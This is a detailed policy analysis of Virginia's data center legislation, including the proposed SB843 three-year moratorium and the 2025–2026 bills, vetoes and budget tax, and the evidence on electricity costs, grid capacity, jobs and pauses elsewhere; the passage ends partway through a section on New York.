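In January 2025, Perry said she did not want to stop data center development in Virginia. She wanted policies to "balance economic opportunity with resource stewardship and fairness for ratepayers", according to Bisnow's *Virginia Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Push To Stem Data Center Growth*. Twenty-one months later, she proposed a three-year halt. In between, she sponsored two bills on whether other customers were paying for the data centers' electricity, and neither seems to have become law. Other legislators had more success, especially in 2026, but none of the new laws limits how many data centers Virginia can approve.

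### The 2025 package

The General Assembly set aside its data center bills in 2024 to wait for JLARC's study. After JLARC published it that December, Perry told reporters that legislators had "a duty to act". She and nine colleagues, two of them Republicans, introduced seven measures in January, as Pluribus News' *Bipartisan package aims to implement Va. data center regulations* reported. At the package's launch, she said "there are no laws to reform" because the industry had grown without any.

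The first of the package's four aims was to protect families and businesses from the cost of new energy infrastructure, according to Rip Sullivan's *Bipartisan legislators look to wrangle Virginia’s data center growth*, an article on a sponsor's website. To serve that aim, Perry's bill, SB960, would have had the SCC determine whether other customers were unreasonably subsidizing data centers and then write rules to "eliminate or minimize" the subsidy, according to Cardinal News' *Bipartisan legislative effort seeks to regulate data center construction in Virginia* (2025).

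Other bills in the package covered public disclosure of energy and water use, noise near homes and schools, and clean energy conditions for the industry's tax break. Delegate Josh Thomas proposed requiring new projects above 25 megawatts to get a state certificate covering their effects on the grid, though he said the state could not use the certificate to veto them.

Most of these ideas failed. Seven of about two dozen data center bills survived the 2025 session, according to Cardinal News (2026), while DLA Piper's *Recent legislative and local actions affecting data center development in Virginia* (2025) counted four out of more than 40. The two sources probably counted different bills as data center bills. SB960 apparently failed too, since Perry raised the same question again a year later.

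The bills that became law mostly concerned how utilities serve large customers. One requires the SCC to consider advanced conductors, which can carry more power than ordinary wires, when utilities build high-voltage lines. Another lets electric cooperatives set up for-profit companies to sell energy services to customers above 90 megawatts. Neither law gave residents or county boards more influence over proposed data centers.

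### Youngkin's two vetoes

HB1601, from Thomas, would have helped county boards more than any other bill. Senator Adam Ebbin sponsored its Senate twin, SB1449. For sites of 100 megawatts or more, HB1601 would have required the noise study that a 2026 law later mandated. It would also have made the wider environmental study mandatory instead of leaving it to each locality. The General Assembly sent the bill to Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, on March 11, 2025. He asked legislators to make the requirements optional and to pass the bill again in 2026 before it could take effect. The Senate refused, and Youngkin vetoed the bill, Cardinal News reported.

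Youngkin argued that local governments should make decisions about data centers, and that Virginia should not let other states overtake it in the industry. Ebbin replied that the bill would have given localities useful information, and he was right that it left the decision with them. Youngkin had a better point about flexibility, because even a county that saw no need for the studies would have had to require them. But the industry doesn't seem to have been very worried, since its representatives told Ebbin they hadn't asked for the veto.

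Youngkin also vetoed a bill from Roem on demand response, in which large customers cut their electricity use when the grid is under strain or shift it to other times. Her original version would have required customers of 25 megawatts or more to work with the large utilities on such programs. The version he vetoed only asked the state's Department of Energy to study them, as JLARC had recommended.

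### What passed in 2026

Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, took office in January 2026 and pledged in her inaugural speech to make "high energy users pay their fair share". Legislators considered 61 data center bills that session and sent her 15, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. The table combines information from MultiState, Virginia Conservation Network and Cardinal News.

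| Bills | Purpose | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB94, HB153 | Noise studies for sites of 100 megawatts or more, and disclosure of the power equipment they need | Law |
| SB253, HB1393 | Make large customers pay more of the cost of supplying them | Passed, and apparently law |
| HB496, SB553 | Report data centers' water use, and estimate it for proposed projects | Passed, but signing unconfirmed |
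| HB284, SB371 | Voluntary programs for large customers to adjust their electricity demand | Law |
| HB892 | Investigate utilities' forecasts of demand | Law |
| SB339 (Perry) | Have the SCC examine whether other customers subsidize large ones | Passed the Senate, then held over to 2027 |
| HB155, SB619 | Require SCC review of large new data centers | Failed |
| HB591 | Share information among data centers, state agencies and grid operators | Held over to 2027 |

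A House subcommittee also held over HB1515, the moratorium bill, to 2027.

SB94 and HB153 revived much of the site assessment bill that Youngkin had vetoed. HB153 first passed the House 90 to 7, so the idea was not very controversial. Roem said she would try again in 2027 to limit data centers to industrial land.

The cost bills were more divisive. SB253 passed the Senate by 21 votes to 18 on party lines and the House by 73 to 23, according to SWVA Today's *General Assembly adjourns without budget, will return April 23*. It would make data centers and other big customers pay more of the cost of the power that utilities buy on PJM's regional market and of the transmission lines and substations that serve those customers. HB1393 sets the threshold for these customers at 25 megawatts, with exceptions for some manufacturers and warehouses that employ at least 200 people.

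The General Assembly later accepted an amendment from Spanberger to what appears to have been SB253. In Virginia, a bill becomes law without a further signature once both houses accept all of the governor's amendments, so SB253 is probably in force. Customers may not notice the change for some time, because legislators delayed it so it would be part of Dominion's regular two-year rate review.

Perry's SB339 partly overlapped with SB253. It would have had the SCC open a formal case on whether other customers were subsidizing large ones, while SB253 directly targeted what large customers pay. Virginia Conservation Network lists SB339 as defeated, but MultiState reports that the General Assembly will consider it again in 2027.

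Under the water bills, utilities would report how much water they supply to data centers, and developers would estimate their future use when they ask for a rezoning or special use permit. Both kinds of information would be public. MultiState and Cardinal News disagree about which bill covers utilities and which covers developers, perhaps because Cardinal News wrote before negotiators settled the final texts.

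The failure of HB155 and SB619 left the largest gap. HB155 would have required any new data center using more than 25 megawatts to get an SCC certificate before operating, and the decision would have depended on the center's effects on other customers' bills, the environment and public health. The developer would also have needed energy storage, zero-carbon power or a plan to reduce demand. No state body has that review role now. HB591 would have helped agencies and grid operators anticipate the growth, but it would not have created such a role.

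### The budget fight over taxes

Virginia doesn't charge sales tax on servers and other equipment for qualifying data centers. To qualify, a company generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs, with lower thresholds in poorer areas. The exemption runs until 2035, and companies that invest enough can keep it until 2040 or 2050, according to Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026).

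JLARC calculated that the sales tax exemption saved data centers $928.6 million in fiscal 2023. SWVA Today put the cost at $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025. That is consistent with the $33.2 billion of tax-free purchases that companies reported for that year, because the sales tax is between 5.3 and 6 percent in most of Virginia. JLARC estimated that the state got back about 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up.

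In February 2026 the Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027. The House wanted to keep it but require companies to use cleaner energy. The two budgets were more than $1 billion apart, and legislators went home on March 14 without agreeing on a final budget. Senator Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, argued that the money should go to Virginia families. House Speaker Don Scott defended the industry's jobs, and Spanberger said the state should honor its contracts with companies. All three are Democrats, and Scott called the dispute "a civil war among Democrats" (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*).

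On June 16, two weeks before the deadline, the Senate offered to keep the exemption and charge data centers a fee on their diesel generators. The proposed fee was $35 to $45 per kilowatt of generator capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Negotiators settled on the electricity tax, which Spanberger said she had first proposed that spring. The final budget kept the exemption without the House's clean energy conditions. It passed on June 22 by 23 votes to 16 in the Senate and 71 to 22 in the House, and Williams Mullen reported that Spanberger signed it on June 30.

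The tax has a yearly cap of $600 million, and the state refunds anything above that to the companies. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, data centers would reach the cap by using about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 6,200 megawatts. That is only about 23 percent more than JLARC's estimate of their demand in late 2024. Past that point, new data centers would add to the load on the grid without raising more tax revenue. The tax also expires on June 30, 2028, when SB843's pause would have two years left.

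Neither side liked the result. Josh Levi, president of the industry group Data Center Coalition, said Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner". Clean Virginia, which lobbies for renewable energy, said a capped two-year tax did not come close to offsetting the exemption, according to Cardinal News' *General Assembly passes a budget consumption tax for data centers included* (2026).

The same budget also addressed some local effects of data centers. Besides the rules on cooling water, it requires DEQ to set noise limits before the end of 2029. The limits take effect in 2030, with fines of $32,500 a day, according to *Virginia legislators advance $205 billion budget including new tax on data centers* (Cline, Heckt and colleagues, 2026). The SCC must also collect data on the centers' use of energy, water and generators.

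### What happened to the study commission?

During the deadlock, House leaders proposed a commission to examine the costs and benefits of the data center industry. It would have recommended laws on energy, air, water and noise in time for the 2027 session, according to Augusta Free Press. Spanberger supported the idea, but environmental groups objected that "the time to study this issue further has passed". The paper, which opposes the tax break, dismissed the plan as a way to put off a decision.

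The final budget gave the work to the Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy instead. Its main task is to review the sales tax exemption, though its instructions also mention other effects of data centers. Lucas told reporters to expect a report in November, but Wingfield gives the deadline as December 15, 2026. It is unclear whether the subcommittee finished early. If it takes until December 15, legislators will get its recommendations about a month before the session opens on January 13.

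A tax committee is poorly placed to do the planning Perry wants. It can recommend what data centers should pay the state, but decisions about power lines and grid capacity depend on the SCC, the utilities and PJM.

### Perry's reasons for a pause

In October 2026, Perry again blamed unchecked growth and presented SB843 as a way to give the state time to plan. The press coverage doesn't quote her on why she switched from regulating the industry as it grew to seeking a moratorium.

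Perry most likely turned to a moratorium because legislation was too slow. The General Assembly waited for a study in 2024, the governor vetoed its site assessment bill in 2025, and in 2026 it postponed or rejected several grid bills. Meanwhile, localities could keep approving projects. But by October 2026 it was no longer true that Virginia had "no laws to reform", so her case for a moratorium depends on how much the new laws leave undone.

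Perry's first complaint was that "families face rising electric bills", and legislators have done the most to address this one. SB253 and Dominion's new rate class for its largest customers aim to stop households from paying for data centers. But *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium* (Heckt, 2026) quotes Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents environmental groups in court, calling the reforms at the SCC "slow" and "incomplete".

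SB253 also appears to cover only Dominion. Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative serves parts of Loudoun and Prince William, the two counties that Perry and Roem come from. By March 2026, it had raised its monthly charge for power costs three times in a year. The electricity tax doesn't help households with their bills either, because the money goes into the state's general fund. Still, Perry proposed the pause before anyone could know how well SB253 would work.

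The new laws do less about transmission lines. SB253 changes who pays for them, and SB94 lets residents learn earlier that a data center will need a new substation or line. Advanced conductors might let utilities build fewer lines, but these measures do little for a family whose farm is on the route of a line that is still necessary.

Perry also said that Virginia "can't even manage the ones already built", but a pause on new approvals wouldn't make existing data centers quieter or cleaner. The 2026 generator law also does little for their neighbors, since it applies to new generators. The noise limits could help them, but not until 2030 unless legislators adopt Spanberger's September 2026 proposal to speed up the work. This timing gives Perry one argument for a long pause, because data centers approved after July 2030 would have to meet the noise limits from the day they opened.

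Perry's case is strongest on total growth. HB892 will require a check on whether utilities' forecasts are realistic, and the demand programs may reduce the strain at peak times, but they are voluntary and the utilities have until 2029 to create them. Nobody has the job of deciding how many large data centers the grid can support. A pause would stop new approvals while the state worked that out. The General Assembly could also create that job without a pause by passing something like HB155, but it rejected that bill in 2026. SB843 is a much bigger step, and the same legislators would have to approve it.

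## What are the arguments for and against the pause, and what does the evidence show?

In November 2026, more than a dozen environmental groups met in Hanover County, north of Richmond, to call for a statewide pause. They met a few hundred feet from a large data center under construction, which the county had approved by right, with no hearing or vote. Some of the groups had fought data centers for years, but the Chesapeake Bay Foundation had not supported a moratorium in the 2026 session. Heckt reported that the foundation changed its position during a severe drought.

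Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition called a "top-down, statewide moratorium" the wrong approach and said many local governments, business leaders and labor unions agreed. Local control makes sense for noise and appearance, which mostly affect people near the site, but it works less well for electricity. Prince William County wrote in early 2026 that local governments have "very limited tools" to manage the effects on the grid and costs.

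### Do data centers raise household bills?

Perry blames data centers for rising electric bills, and Virginia Conservation Network argues that their growth will shift costs onto families "under current rules". The industry's best reply is JLARC's 2024 finding that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them. Both sides could be right, because data centers can pay their fair share of the system's costs and still make the system more expensive.

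For JLARC's study, the consulting firm E3 calculated how much of Dominion's costs each group of customers should pay. The results were close to the shares Dominion used to set its rates. Dominion assigned households 55 percent of transmission costs, and E3 would have assigned them 53 percent. Dominion assigned 16 percent to the group that included most data centers, and E3 would have assigned it 18 percent. The shares of generation costs differed by no more than one percentage point.

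Growth can still raise other customers' bills, and it does so differently for each part of the bill:

- **Generation** charges cover power plants, fuel and power that the utility buys from others. If Dominion builds a plant to meet data center demand, it recovers the cost over decades, and other customers pay part of it.
- **Transmission** charges cover high-voltage lines. A new line adds to the total that regulators divide among customers, even if most of the new demand comes from data centers.
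- **Distribution** charges cover substations and local lines. Data centers pay for nearly all of their own, through minimum payments to Dominion or direct charges from cooperatives.

Generation charges also include the cost of capacity, which is a promise that a power plant will be available when the grid needs it. PJM, the regional grid operator, requires utilities to secure enough capacity for their expected demand plus a reserve, and it runs auctions to set the price.

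A shortage of power plants can raise costs for all customers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a region needs 100 identical plants, and each owner receives $50 million a year for keeping its plant available. New data centers create a need for one more plant, but its owner wants $60 million. If the auction pays every plant the same price, the total annual cost rises from $5 billion to $6.06 billion. The data centers pay $60 million, the same price per plant as everyone else, but the other customers now pay $1 billion more for the 100 plants they already needed.

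Dominion's customers have some protection from this because Dominion owns many of its power plants. The cooperatives buy most of their power, though they try to keep what they buy for data centers separate from other members' supply.

JLARC estimated how much data center growth would add to a typical Dominion household's monthly generation and transmission charges, which were about $90 in 2023. The figures are in 2024 dollars, so they exclude inflation.

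| Scenario | Added cost per month by 2030 | Added cost per month by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities meet all forecast demand | $22 to $23 | $33 to $37 |
| Utilities meet half of it | $6 to $7 | $14 |

The higher figures in the first row assume utilities also comply with the Virginia Clean Economy Act, which requires them to phase out carbon-emitting power plants by 2050. All the estimates leave out distribution costs and many of the lines Dominion would need within its own region, so they may be too low.

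However, JLARC assumed that regulators would keep dividing costs in the usual way, and they have since changed their methods. Dominion's largest customers now have their own rate class. In August 2026 the SCC ordered Dominion to charge some transmission costs directly to data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*). The SCC also said it might consider doing the same for lines farther from the data centers, which account for much of the shared cost. The 2026 cost-allocation law should also shift more of the cost to data centers.

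These changes weaken the argument that households will subsidize data centers, but they can't fully solve the problem of higher market prices. JLARC warned that even new customer classes and rate methods might not protect anyone from those prices.

Higher bills alone don't prove Perry's point, because utilities also raise rates to cover fuel, storm repairs and inflation. A recent rate increase added $137 million to Dominion's net income (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*), but that figure doesn't show how much of the rate increase was due to data centers.

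Households also face a risk if the growth doesn't last. If a data center closes early, the remaining customers cover what is still owed on the lines built for it. Virginia also lets customers above 90 megawatts buy their power from another supplier, so a data center could leave Dominion after the utility has built a plant to serve it. Dominion estimated that if every eligible customer left, the cost to the remaining customers could exceed $600 million a year, or about $150 for a typical household.

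A pause would limit how many new data centers could create these risks, but it wouldn't stop existing ones from leaving. It could make the problem worse if Dominion had already built for growth that the pause then prevented. Long contracts with minimum payments address the risk more directly. In Ohio, for example, a utility proposed that large data centers pay, for at least 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the power they expected to need, even if they used less.

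Supporters can reply that protections should come before more growth. Prince William Conservation Alliance's *Four Pillars* (2025) shows that Perry's unsuccessful 2025 bill would have shielded other customers from unfair new costs until the SCC had safeguards in place. The bill would have done this without stopping construction, and legislators could still try that approach.

### Can the grid keep up?

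Virginia's electricity demand was almost flat from 2006 to 2020 because efficiency gains offset population growth. Then data centers changed the trend. Researchers at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center forecast for JLARC that demand would double within ten years if nothing limited it. They based the forecast on past electricity use and used developers' requests for power only to check the result. PJM's forecast was similar.

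Meeting all of that demand would be extremely hard. Virginia had about 36,000 megawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and E3 calculated that it would need at least 54,000 more by 2040, about 35,000 of them for data centers. Without the clean energy law, utilities would have to add a 1,500-megawatt gas plant almost every year for 15 years. Even meeting half of the demand would take one every two years, about as fast as Dominion built plants in its busiest recent period.

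Dominion's latest long-range plan, filed with the SCC on October 15, 2026, calls for nearly 9,000 megawatts of new gas plants, more than its current Virginia gas fleet, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). That equals about six of the large plants in E3's model. The easier scenario requires one such plant every two years for 15 years, or about 11,000 megawatts, so Dominion's plan falls somewhat short, though other companies could build plants too.

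Critics also worry about land use. One says in Seltzer's *Data center regulation was a hot topic in General Assembly* that energy and water projects would affect 100 times more land than the data centers themselves. That seems high, but the extra land could still be large. By JLARC's figures, a solar farm in Virginia needs about 7.5 acres per megawatt and averages around a quarter of its maximum output over a year, so supplying a 150-megawatt campus entirely from solar would take about 4,500 acres. The critic's ratio would be right only if the campus covered 45 acres. A gas plant would need much less land.

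Opponents of a pause can point out that a shortage of power doesn't have to cause blackouts, because utilities can make large new customers wait for transmission upgrades. In 2022, Dominion stopped connecting new data centers in Loudoun for three months while it dealt with a transmission problem. Two years later, it told customers that large new connections would take one to three years longer than before. JLARC concluded that this system was keeping the transmission network reliable.

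Generation is a bigger concern. PJM plans transmission lines for the whole region, but it can't order anyone to build a power plant or stop an owner from closing one. In 2024, PJM projected that the region could fall 1,663 megawatts short of the capacity it needs by 2029–30. New power plants usually take at least five years to develop and build, and many proposed plants never reach construction.

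Some proposed data centers won't be built. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build only where it gets the best offer, or it may fail to find a tenant. Data centers also often use less power than their owners request. In an example from JLARC, customers asked Dominion for 2,000 megawatts, but Dominion expected them to use only 1,000 and would build transmission for that lower amount. And because a few technology companies account for much of the industry, demand could fall noticeably if one of them scaled back its AI plans.

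But there is evidence to support the forecast. Its first five years are consistent with the growth that JLARC's consultants expected from signed utility and construction agreements, announced projects and national research. One cooperative expected developers to build sites needing 4,000 megawatts in its territory, almost as much as all of Virginia's data centers used in 2024.

Utilities have an interest in this growth because they earn a return on what they build. Dominion's profit for the second quarter of 2026 beat expectations as demand from data centers rose (Saha and Kearney, 2026, *Top US data center-serving utility Dominion tops profit estimates*). By November, utility executives across the country were talking less about data centers and more about affordable power (Lutz, 2026, *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*).

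Supporters of the pause have the better evidence on power supply. The grid can probably stay reliable by making data centers wait, but utilities are unlikely to build fast enough to serve everyone who wants power. A pause would reduce the amount of construction, but Virginia would need roughly 18,000 to 22,000 megawatts of new capacity by 2040 even if no more data centers came, mostly because E3 expected cheap renewable energy to replace imports and older plants.

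### Would a pause cost jobs and tax revenue?

Riley warned that states seen as "closed for business" could lose investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue to their neighbors. When Youngkin vetoed the site assessment bill in 2025, he cited JLARC's estimate that the industry supports 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in labor income and $9.1 billion of Virginia's GDP each year. These figures are just over 1 percent of the state's totals.

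The Weldon Cooper Center produced these figures with IMPLAN, a common economic modeling program that traces how one industry's spending supports other businesses. The researchers started with data centers' average yearly spending from fiscal 2021 to 2023. They counted all construction spending but only a quarter of equipment spending, because most servers come from outside Virginia, and left out land purchases. They also adjusted the model for the industry's unusually high electricity costs and low labor costs. The total covers data center and construction workers, their suppliers, and businesses such as restaurants where these workers spend their wages.

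| | Construction | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total jobs | 59,000 | 15,000 |
| Jobs directly in the industry | 35,000 | 4,400 |
| Contribution to Virginia's GDP | $6.4 billion | $2.7 billion |

The 4,400 operations workers don't include contractors, such as electricians and security guards, who work at data centers full time. Including them, JLARC put the number at over 8,000. A typical large building has about 50 permanent workers, compared with around 1,500 at the busiest point of construction.

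A pause would eliminate fewer than 74,000 jobs, because data centers already running would keep their workers and many approved projects could continue. But about 80 percent of the jobs depend on construction, so Virginia needs a steady supply of new projects to keep them. A building takes 12 to 18 months to complete and a campus can take five years or more, so most of the losses would come late in the pause or after it. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many jobs SB843 would eliminate.

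The building trades have good reason to worry about a gap in work. An electrical workers' union representative in Northern Virginia told JLARC that the union's apprenticeship program had grown from 300 people per course to 500 because of data centers. Steady work lets people move from one project to the next without leaving the state. A fully trained electrician can earn about $116,000 a year before overtime, often without a college degree.

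However, some of these workers would find other jobs in Virginia. At a legislative hearing in November 2026, Senator Lucas asked whether data centers were "consuming all of the labor" and leaving too few workers to build homes. Nobody at the hearing answered her, according to All Virginia News' *Louise Lucas slams data centers for paying construction workers too much* (2026), which mocked the question. The question matters because models like IMPLAN usually assume that an industry can hire more workers without taking them from other employers. If electricians are scarce, the state would lose fewer jobs from a pause than the model implies, though some workers would probably earn less.

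The state could otherwise spend the money it gives up through the sales tax exemption. When the researchers accounted for this, the industry's contribution fell to about 69,000 jobs and $8.6 billion of GDP. The model doesn't subtract environmental or health costs.

Data centers probably support more jobs now, because companies' tax-free purchases roughly doubled from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025. But the number of jobs has probably not doubled, because much of that money goes to computer makers outside Virginia.

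**Local tax revenue** varies much more from place to place. Data centers provided 31 percent of Loudoun's local tax revenue in fiscal 2023 and 7 percent of Prince William's. Both counties used some of the money to lower real estate taxes, while Mecklenburg used its data center revenue to build schools. Data centers also need few local services because they bring few workers whose children would attend county schools.

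Most of Loudoun's existing revenue would continue during a pause. Counties tax the value of the computers, which falls each year, but companies usually replace them about every five years, and the taxable value rises again. Loudoun would mainly lose revenue growth, which could cause problems if its budget depended on it.

Counties hoping for their first data center could lose more, because they don't have revenue from existing ones. How much they lost would depend partly on their own tax rates. JLARC found that counties could collect from $400,000 to $10.8 million over five years from a data center with $150 million of computer equipment. A county at the low end would give up much less by waiting until 2030.

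### Would the projects move to other states?

Riley is probably right that some would. Every state bordering Virginia offers data centers a sales tax exemption, and companies that train AI models can often choose distant sites. But many customers need their data centers close by, and Northern Virginia has fiber networks and skilled workers that would be hard to replace quickly. Some developers would wait for the pause to end, and others might cancel their plans. No published study shows how many would do each.

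How a pause would affect Virginia's electricity bills depends partly on where the projects go instead. Virginia is in PJM's electricity market, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Ohio and the Chicago area, where the data center industry is also growing.

| Where a developer builds instead | Effect on Virginia's transmission costs | Effect on Virginia's power prices |
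|---|---|---|
| Ohio, inside PJM | Avoids most of the increase | Prices could still rise |
| Georgia, outside PJM | Avoids the increase | Avoids most of the increase |
| Virginia, after July 2030 | Delays the increase | Delays the increase |

JLARC made the same point about Ohio and other PJM states, warning that growth there could raise energy prices across the region even if Virginia slowed its own. An Ohio project would be somewhat better for Virginia's ratepayers than a local one, because Dominion wouldn't have to build plants and lines for it and because power prices can rise further in areas where the transmission lines bringing in electricity are already full. But Virginia would get no tax revenue from the project and might still pay part of its cost.

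The case for a pause is stronger for local problems, since a data center built in Ohio instead wouldn't disturb Virginians. Elena Schlossberg of the Coalition to Protect Prince William County opposes any new connection that would take a Virginian's property or expose them to more diesel fumes. The property concern is serious, because new transmission lines can cross private land. The fumes seem to be a smaller problem across the region, since JLARC's study found that data center generators produced less than 4 percent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions, although DEQ was still checking for harm close to the sites.

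### What could three years change?

Heckt reported that about 280 of the roughly 680 data centers operating or planned in Virginia are only planned or proposed. JLARC had already expected the state's capacity to double within a few years because of projects under construction or in early development. Much of this growth could continue during the pause, unless the bill's limits on air permits and power lines stopped projects that already had local approval.

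Most of the projects that SB843 would block would otherwise start using power in the 2030s. A developer who applied in mid-2027 would need local approval, a utility connection that could take years, and more than a year of construction. The pause would therefore do little to reduce the added $6 to $23 a month that JLARC projected for 2030.

The pause could save households more later. By 2040, household costs in JLARC's two scenarios differ by $19 to $23 a month, but the lower scenario assumes that utilities meet only half of the forecast demand. A three-year pause would probably reduce demand much less than that, especially if developers caught up after 2030, so the saving would be smaller too.

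Three years is also too short to plan and build most new power plants. The pause may help transmission more, because some large projects have already begun. PJM wants $3.5 billion of Virginia transmission projects, proposed in December 2023 and mostly meant for data centers, to be ready by June 2027. JLARC doubted that schedule because major lines often take five to seven years. At that pace, the projects would be finished between late 2028 and late 2030, so utilities could complete most of them during the pause.

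Regulators could get more done in that time. The SCC could decide whether data centers should pay directly for more of the transmission system, and Dominion would go through at least one regular rate review under the new cost rules. By 2030, legislators would have evidence they lack now about whether those rules protect households. They would get much of that evidence without a pause, but localities would approve more data centers in the meantime.

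The groups that met in Hanover want a pause to last until stricter rules are in place, whereas the pause under SB843 would end on a fixed date. They also want it to start sooner. "We don't have six months," Schlossberg said in November 2026, more than seven months before SB843 would take effect.

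## How does SB843 compare with other data center pauses?

The governors of New York and Texas ordered statewide pauses on data center approvals in the summer of 2026, and Loudoun County's supervisors voted on November 17 for a pause of about a year. SB843 would have a longer fixed term than any of these, and it is the only one of the four that would stop both local and state approvals.

McGuireWoods counted data center moratorium bills in at least 15 states in 2026, and more than 100 local governments enacted bans or restrictions. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban in June with 88 percent support. The measures closest to SB843 differ mainly in which step of a project they stop.

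| Measure | Who is bound | What stops | Minimum size | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB843 | Localities and state agencies | Land use approvals and state permits | None reported | July 2027 to July 2030 |
| HB1515, Virginia | Localities | Final land use approvals | Apparently 1 megawatt | Until July 2028 at the latest |
| Loudoun County's pause | The county | Approvals for data centers and substations | Unclear | 10 or 12 months from November 2026 |
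| New York's bill | The state environmental agency | Its permits | 20 megawatts | One year |
| New York's executive order | State agencies | State permits | Set in the order | Up to one year from July 2026 |
| Texas's executive order | Probably the grid operator and utilities | New grid connections | Unclear | Until the state finishes an audit |

### HB1515 and the other Virginia bills

Delegate Irene Shin, a Democrat from Fairfax County, introduced HB1515 on January 23, 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) would bar localities from giving final approval to a new data center until utilities had met "all pending requests" from data centers for distribution service or until July 1, 2028, whichever came first.

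Like SB843, the bill covered site plans, so it would have stopped by-right projects too. But it did not restrict state agencies, so a campus with an approved site plan could still have obtained its air permit and power.

Tying the pause to the connection backlog was sensible, but the bill's wording would probably have kept it from working. The bill didn't specify whether "pending" covered only requests made by a certain date or later ones too, and one unmet request anywhere in Virginia might have kept the moratorium going in every county. It also counted only requests for distribution service, while many of the largest campuses connect directly to the high-voltage network. In practice, the pause would probably have run until July 2028.

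Sources disagree about how HB1515 ended. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, marks it as dead on March 14, 2026, the day the session adjourned. FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* shows that the House Rules Committee voted on February 6 to continue it to 2027. Both are partly right, because a continued bill in Virginia survives only until a fall deadline, which the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Virginia General Assembly Session Calendar* put at November 16, 2026.

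House clerk Paul Nardo told Royal Examiner that any continued bill that missed the deadline would die before the 2027 session. He expected most to die, since usually only the House Appropriations Committee meets between sessions. HB1515 was in the Rules Committee, and there is no sign that the committee took it up again. The bill was still pending after February but almost certainly died in November.

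The same deadline applied to Perry's SB339, on whether other customers subsidize large ones, and to HB591, on a statewide data center policy. If committees did not act on these bills in time, supporters will have to file new ones in 2027.

Shin or another legislator could also file HB1515 again under a new number. In October 2026, Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported that legislators would debate "a slate of bills" to halt data center development, including SB843. It is unclear who sponsors the other bills, how long their pauses would last, or whether they would bind state agencies as SB843 would.

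### Loudoun's pause

By July 2026, Loudoun County had over 250 data centers and was considering a pause on all new applications, according to WTOP News' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). The supervisors approved a pause in November, but reports differ on its length. Cornfield (2026), in *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects*, described a 12-month delay in approvals for data centers and electrical substations. EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026) also reports a one-year pause, and adds that the county wants to review the environmental and energy effects. But on the night of the vote, Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reported that the pause would last 10 months.

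Whichever length is right, Loudoun County's pause would still be in force on July 1, 2027. If SB843 became law, Loudoun could go straight from its own pause to the state's, and developers there would have less chance to win rezonings beforehand. Most other counties would still face a rush of developers seeking rezonings before the state's pause began.

The effect of the pause also depends on whether the county has stopped accepting applications or only stopped approving them. If it still accepts and reviews them, a backlog of reviewed applications could be ready for votes in late 2027. If it doesn't, developers will have to start from the beginning.

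The press accounts don't explain the legal basis for the pause. The supervisors may simply be putting off rezonings and special exceptions, which the law already leaves to their discretion. That would fit their attorney's July warning about projects that staff approve without a board vote.

Loudoun County had let 23 data center projects continue under older rules, an arrangement known as grandfathering. On September 1, the supervisors delayed a proposal that would have stopped them, according to *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026). The November pause may not affect these projects if they need only staff approval, which could leave a large gap. SB843 would stop any that still lacked an approved site plan in July 2027.

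Including substations strengthens the pause, because a data center can't use grid power without one. Twelve days before the vote on the pause, the board had used its power over substations to bargain with Dominion. Vantage Data Centers was running a campus in Sterling on natural gas turbines around the clock because Dominion couldn't supply the campus until 2040. Neighbors had complained for months about emissions and a constant high-pitched noise.

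Dominion agreed to supply the campus with power in about two years, after which Vantage would dismantle the turbines. The board voted 6-3 to approve Dominion's nearby Golden Substation. The SCC had already approved the power lines that the substation would connect to, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026).

The Sterling case also shows how a pause on substations could backfire. If the board had delayed the Golden Substation for a year, Dominion might not have agreed to replace the turbines early. A developer that can't get a substation has more reason to generate its own power, which SB843 would largely rule out for new campuses.

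### What other counties want

Loudoun's pause doesn't bind its neighbors, so a developer can still look for land in Prince William or farther south. The statewide moratorium that Spotsylvania's supervisors requested would avoid that problem, but Governor Spanberger's September plan "stops short of a moratorium", according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026).

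In September 2026, Prince William County's supervisors used their ordinary zoning powers to end automatic approvals for data centers, in a unanimous vote (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). The board can still approve any project, so this isn't a pause. But it could make a later pause more effective, because the board must now vote on every new data center and can delay each one.

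Supervisor Kenny Boddye wants the state to give counties clear authority to impose such delays, and he planned to try to get this request onto the county's legislative agenda. Kiser noted that Boddye had received substantial campaign contributions from data center developers and landowners and works for a firm marketing a data center site in West Virginia.

Boddye made his request three months before Loudoun acted. If the General Assembly granted it, Loudoun's pause would have a stronger legal basis, but each county would still decide for itself whether to pause approvals.

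### New York stops state permits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. The Senate vote was 43 to 17, according to TechInformed. The act is separate from Senate Bill 9144, which had no fixed end date.

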